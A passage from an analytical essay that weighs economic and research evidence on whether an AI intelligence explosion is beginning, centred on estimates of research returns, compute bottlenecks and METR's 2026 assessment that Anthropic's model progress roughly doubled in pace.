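Share prices are even harder to interpret. Expected growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would end them. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around the releases.

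Wachter and Wachter looked at corporate spending instead. Technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, so the size of that investment should indicate how much growth they expect. The paper's scenarios imply a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-run growth of about 7% a year. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the uncertainty also makes people want safe savings. This is evidence about what executives believe, and they may be wrong. Railway companies once invested on expectations that proved far too high.

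Markets could also be wrong. Normally, investors who spot a mistake correct it by trading against it. Someone who thought a Singularity was near could bet on falling bond prices, but might have to pay to keep the bet open for years before other investors agreed. Few professional investors could hold a position that looked wrong for that long. And nobody has measured the returns to AI research, and bond traders have no special knowledge of them, so we can't infer them from bond prices.

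### How late the statistics would be

Economists expect a delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in which measured productivity falls before it rises. For example, if a company has a tenth of its staff spend a year redesigning its work around AI, its recorded output falls because statisticians do not count the new way of working as something the company has produced.

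The J-curve explains why a few years of flat productivity are weak evidence against AI, but believers cannot use this explanation indefinitely. The investment must eventually raise productivity, and a company that redesigned its work in 2025 should see gains well before 2035.

An intelligence explosion could also fail to show up in economic statistics for another reason. National accounts value the research that companies do for themselves mostly at cost. If an AI company spent the same amount as last year and made ten times as much progress, the recorded value of its research would not change. The difference would appear only when customers paid for the results.

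Even then, the effect on economic growth would be small at first. If the new AI products made up 0.1% of the economy and their output doubled every year, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.8 in the fourth. These amounts are all within the normal range of variation. The products would add about 3 points in the sixth year, but the explosion inside the AI companies would have begun several years earlier.

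Normal economic statistics are therefore strong evidence against the claim that an economy-wide take-off has already begun, but very weak evidence against the claim that an explosion will start inside AI companies within five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal figures are 95% likely if no Singularity is coming, 5% likely if the take-off has begun, and 85% likely if the explosion is coming. Normal figures would then favour the skeptic by 19 to 1 over someone who says the take-off has begun, but by only 1.1 to 1 over someone who expects the explosion.

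A rise in productivity growth would also be ambiguous evidence, since electricity and computers each raised productivity growth without a Singularity. The evidence would be more persuasive if growth kept rising after the first burst, in industries that don't make computers, while capital's share of income rose by several percentage points a year instead of half a point.

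## Tests in the record of AI research

If AI can speed up its own development, the effect should appear inside AI companies years before it appears in the national accounts. But faster research alone would be weak evidence for a singularity, because most skeptics also expect AI to be a useful research tool. The two sides disagree about what happens as AI takes over more of the research.

The table compares a believer who expects self-sustaining acceleration with a skeptic who expects capable AI but thinks diminishing returns or a bottleneck will hold it back.

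| What to measure | Believer expects | Skeptic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress at constant computing power | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last | A faster spell, then slower doublings |
| Effect of automating more of the research | The pace keeps rising | The pace hardly changes, because the remaining tasks limit it |
| Returns to research (r) once AI does most of it | Above 1 for many doublings | Soon below 1 |
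| Computing power needed to test an idea | Grows more slowly than the largest training runs | Grows in step with the largest training runs |
| Research tasks that still need people | Fewer every few months | The same few, such as choosing problems and judging results |

Researchers have to account for computing power because companies keep buying more chips, which can speed up progress even if AI does no research. AI companies publish only some of the figures needed for this. Chan and colleagues describe the voluntary reports as incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider requiring standard ones.

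### Estimates of r

In the simplest model, research that AI has fully automated accelerates itself if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If twice the research effort brings twice the pace, and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 37 months with an r of 1.2, and after 14 months with an r of 1.9.

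All these estimates may be too high, because researchers' computing power was growing during the years studied. To correct them, economists would need to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI workers.

### Can more thinking replace more computing?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) added computing power for experiments to the feedback equation. In its model, research effort combines thinking, by people or AI, with computing power. Once AI can do a researcher's work, better software increases the amount of thinking, but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Whether an intelligence explosion follows then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

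| Elasticity | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight of thinking in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as research advances |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, an r of 1.4 is enough for an explosion only if thinking has a weight of more than 71%. Below 1, the condition is so demanding that, if it were met, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

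The estimate of the elasticity comes from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and for every 1% fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.58% more of it per employee. An elasticity that high means computing power and thinking can easily replace each other, so a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

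But researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than a certain amount of computing. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with experiments in place of computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better software doesn't help either, because it makes the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

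The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, and it reversed the result. The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did. Both versions rest on only 27 yearly records, almost all from before AI did any significant research.

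Under this model, the next thing to measure is how small an experiment can be and still predict the results of a full-scale training run. AI companies could report this size as a fraction of their largest run. If experiments a thousandth the size are enough, researchers can run a thousand times as many. This gives them a faster start, but the bottleneck remains as long as the fraction stays at a thousandth. The bottleneck would weaken if AI kept finding ways to learn from relatively smaller experiments, so a fraction that shrank year after year would be good evidence for the believer.

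### What AI does without help

According to company data cited by Naam, AI models inside OpenAI completed 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, with no human intervention. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and the task length they could handle at that rate had not clearly increased by July 2026. On METR's tidier programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about three hours.

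Suppose a research project has twenty short steps and an AI completes each one unaided 86% of the time, independently of the others. It would finish the project alone only 5% of the time. But a person would have to step in only about three times, and could do other work in between. AI can therefore speed up research considerably while remaining almost useless as an independent researcher.

Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development under only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Naam notes that the company recorded no cases of AI completing such work with full autonomy. Both can be true because under high-level supervision a person still sets the direction and checks the result.

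To test whether AI could manage without that person, researchers could give AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and ask the papers' authors to judge the results. If the agents did all the engineering and the authors still rejected their work, that would suggest that judgement is harder to automate than programming. Two such trials would prove little, though, because an AI that satisfied the judges half the time would still fail both trials a quarter of the time. The judges might also undervalue a different approach because they had solved the same problems themselves.

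Some published results are more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also report that AI sometimes predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and predicting which ideas will succeed is only part of running a good research programme. But skeptics who expect human judgement to remain the bottleneck should be surprised if results like these become common.

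### How a capability index works

To measure the pace of AI progress, researchers need one scale that covers several years of models. No single test can provide it, because a test that is hard enough for this year's models was hopeless for those of three years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by Epoch AI, combines many tests. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores:

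expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply a test's scores rise with ability. If s is 0.2, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when it is ten points above, and 12% when it is ten points below. Models from neighbouring years share some tests, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common.

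Points on the index have no natural meaning. A rule of thumb that Naam attributes to Epoch equates five points with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, its pace on the index rises 1.9-fold. By this rule, the models' time horizon grows fourfold in the first year and about fourteenfold in the second. Even a constant number of points per year therefore means exponential growth in the horizon.

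An index can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found that two straight lines, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, best described three of them. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from a machine learning test called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Companies had made several changes within a few months, such as using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting models spend more computing power on each answer, so it is hard to say which one mattered. But people had introduced the new methods, so such an acceleration can happen without a feedback loop.

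### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

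METR's staff thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would make a large acceleration in AI progress surprising, since some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause it. By the end of the project, most of those who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

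| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, on its version of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |

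The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the choice of method, and under some methods the acceleration nearly disappears. METR included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their inclusion helps explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

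METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated what its models could do, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real progress. Anthropic may also really have accelerated more than its rivals, in which case the result would not describe the industry.

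METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Epoch's results give one reason to take this seriously. Suppose Anthropic's models had begun improving 2.5 times as fast when the company released its first reasoning model in February 2025, and had kept that pace. The earlier period would then contain twelve slow months and eight fast ones, averaging 1.6 times the slow pace. Progress after October 2025 would appear to have accelerated by a factor of about 1.6, although the pace had not changed since February. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

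### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It considered this very uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the overall pace has risen to 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 times if it has tripled.

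METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though training compute could still have contributed as much as before. If bigger training runs had supplied half of the earlier progress and still supplied the same amount, the contribution from other sources would have had to triple to account for the increase. Believers can reasonably find this impressive, but METR's conclusion covers only training. A company can also speed up its progress by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments or for running AI assistants.

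Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace.

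In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and said that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging how much the tools help.

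Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the amount of code produced rather than on opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. His estimate is much lower than eightfold because programming is only part of research. For example, if programming has a weight of one-third and other work stays the same, the standard formula for an elasticity of substitution of 1 gives 8^(1/3), or a doubling. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or programs that a busy researcher would not have thought worth writing.

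Doubling each researcher's output would also less than double the pace of progress if experiments need more computing power too. METR's estimate, the polls and the code count all suggest that AI is helping, but they differ on how much. The help comes mainly from AI assisting people, though METR's interviews gave some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### The missing bottleneck and the missing evidence

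METR considered algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it had no confidence in this conclusion.

METR and the skeptics could both be right. METR was looking for limits on progress itself, but an obstacle can hold the pace at twice its old level without preventing progress. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and inferred that there was a significant risk of further acceleration. That inference depends on METR being able to notice an obstacle a year in advance, which is doubtful because its view of the obstacles kept changing.

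Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers with a number and very little of the explanation that would show whether the acceleration can continue.

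Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. But its earlier public statements had understated the speedup. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

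The difference between 1.9 and 2 is far too small to matter scientifically, but companies may use such numbers to decide when to begin stronger precautions. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

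McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". That analysis would be most valuable if it included an account of progress at fixed computing power.

### Who changed their minds

METR's own staff, who had not expected a substantial acceleration, changed their minds most clearly. Mowshowitz reported that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, but he made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Judged by recorded predictions, METR's result therefore favours people who expected a large acceleration early, though the top of Greenblatt's range, 1.3, is also the lowest figure that would not surprise METR.

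Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and suggested that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation concerns how much of the work AI does, so a skeptic can accept it and still expect the last few tasks, or a shortage of experiments, to limit the pace of research.

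### How strong is the loop?

Naam's argument against an explosion, published in September, is consistent with AI speeding up research. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and admitted that forecasters who doubted AI had often been wrong.

In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement must lead to at least one more. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, each improvement would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 more, and the whole chain would add only 11% to 25% to the original improvement. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI is responsible for most of a doubling, because the two estimates measure different things. METR estimated how much all of today's AI contributes to the pace of research, while Naam's factor of five to ten concerns how much each new improvement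 adds to that contribution.

METR's figures allow a rough comparison between the speedup AI provides and the speedup a self-sustaining software loop would need. In the feedback equation with r = 1.4, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.65, other things equal. To sustain the acceleration on its own, AI's speedup must therefore grow by a factor of at least 1.65 per doubling. Suppose that over the past year AI went from providing no speedup to the factor of 1.7 calculated above, while software efficiency doubled twice. The speedup then grew by a factor of 1.3 per doubling, which on a logarithmic scale is about half of what the loop needs. If half of AI's improvement came from larger training runs instead of better software, the software loop has only about a quarter of the necessary strength.

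That is close to the bottom of Naam's range, although the inputs are rough guesses and the calculation is not his. The result is also an average over the year. If AI's help is now growing much faster, as the polls of Anthropic's staff suggest, the loop could be nearer the threshold. So METR's doubling and Naam's doubts can both be right about 2026 and still lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

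Test scores may also overstate progress in real research, as Naam's comparison suggests. METR acknowledged this limit in its assessment, since Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. If the pace of improvement on those tasks has doubled while the ability to choose good research directions has kept improving at its old rate, the figure of 1.9 overstates the acceleration that matters for an explosion.

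### Why one doubling fits both views

A single doubling of the pace can be the start of an explosion or the whole benefit of a new tool. The feedback equation produces both outcomes even with the same returns to research. In the table, r is 1.4 in both columns, and software efficiency doubled every 12 months before AI began to help. In the middle column, AI doubles the effective research effort once, and then only human effort grows, at its old rate. In the last column, AI does all the research from then on, using a fixed stock of computers.

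| Years after the pace doubles | Pace after a one-time boost | Pace if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | no finite value |

The one-time boost fades because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. AI would have to add about 65% to the effective research effort every year, on top of the normal growth in human effort, just to keep the pace at twice its old level. A skeptic therefore has to explain a doubled pace that lasts several years, even if it rises no further. More computing power for experiments or AI tools that keep improving because of outside investment could explain it.

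METR's result is also weaker evidence than a doubling that everyone could verify. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a real doubling has a 60% chance if a Singularity is coming and a 20% chance if none is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if one had happened and 25% of the time if none had. The likelihood ratio of its report is only 1.6. A skeptic's probability of a Singularity would rise from 2% to about 3%, and a believer's from 30% to 41%.

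A second measurement would be much more informative, because by October 2027 the two paths in the table would differ by more than a factor of two, enough to detect even with errors as large as METR's. Real development will probably fall between the paths for a while, since AI does not yet do all the research. But if AI's share of the work rose from a quarter to nine-tenths and the acceleration faded, that would be strong evidence for a bottleneck or for steeply diminishing returns. If successive doublings at constant computing power took, say, 8, 6 and 4.5 months, the skeptic would have to explain why the next should take longer.

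Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for this test. They could instead measure how much computing power this year's methods need to train a model as good as last year's best, then repeat the comparison every few months. This would separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. The companies would also have to report how much computing went into finding the better methods, since the comparison would not show it.

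Researchers can use public records to check for acceleration without access to a company. In a note listed by METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for it in dated discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer to research output than test scores are, but AI could also find many more of them simply because companies are running more copies of it. Algorithms are the most relevant of these fields because better algorithms can improve AI itself.

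A deliberate slowdown would make any of these tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. If they do, and the acceleration fades, that will be evidence for the skeptic only to the extent that the companies disclose how much research they chose not to do.
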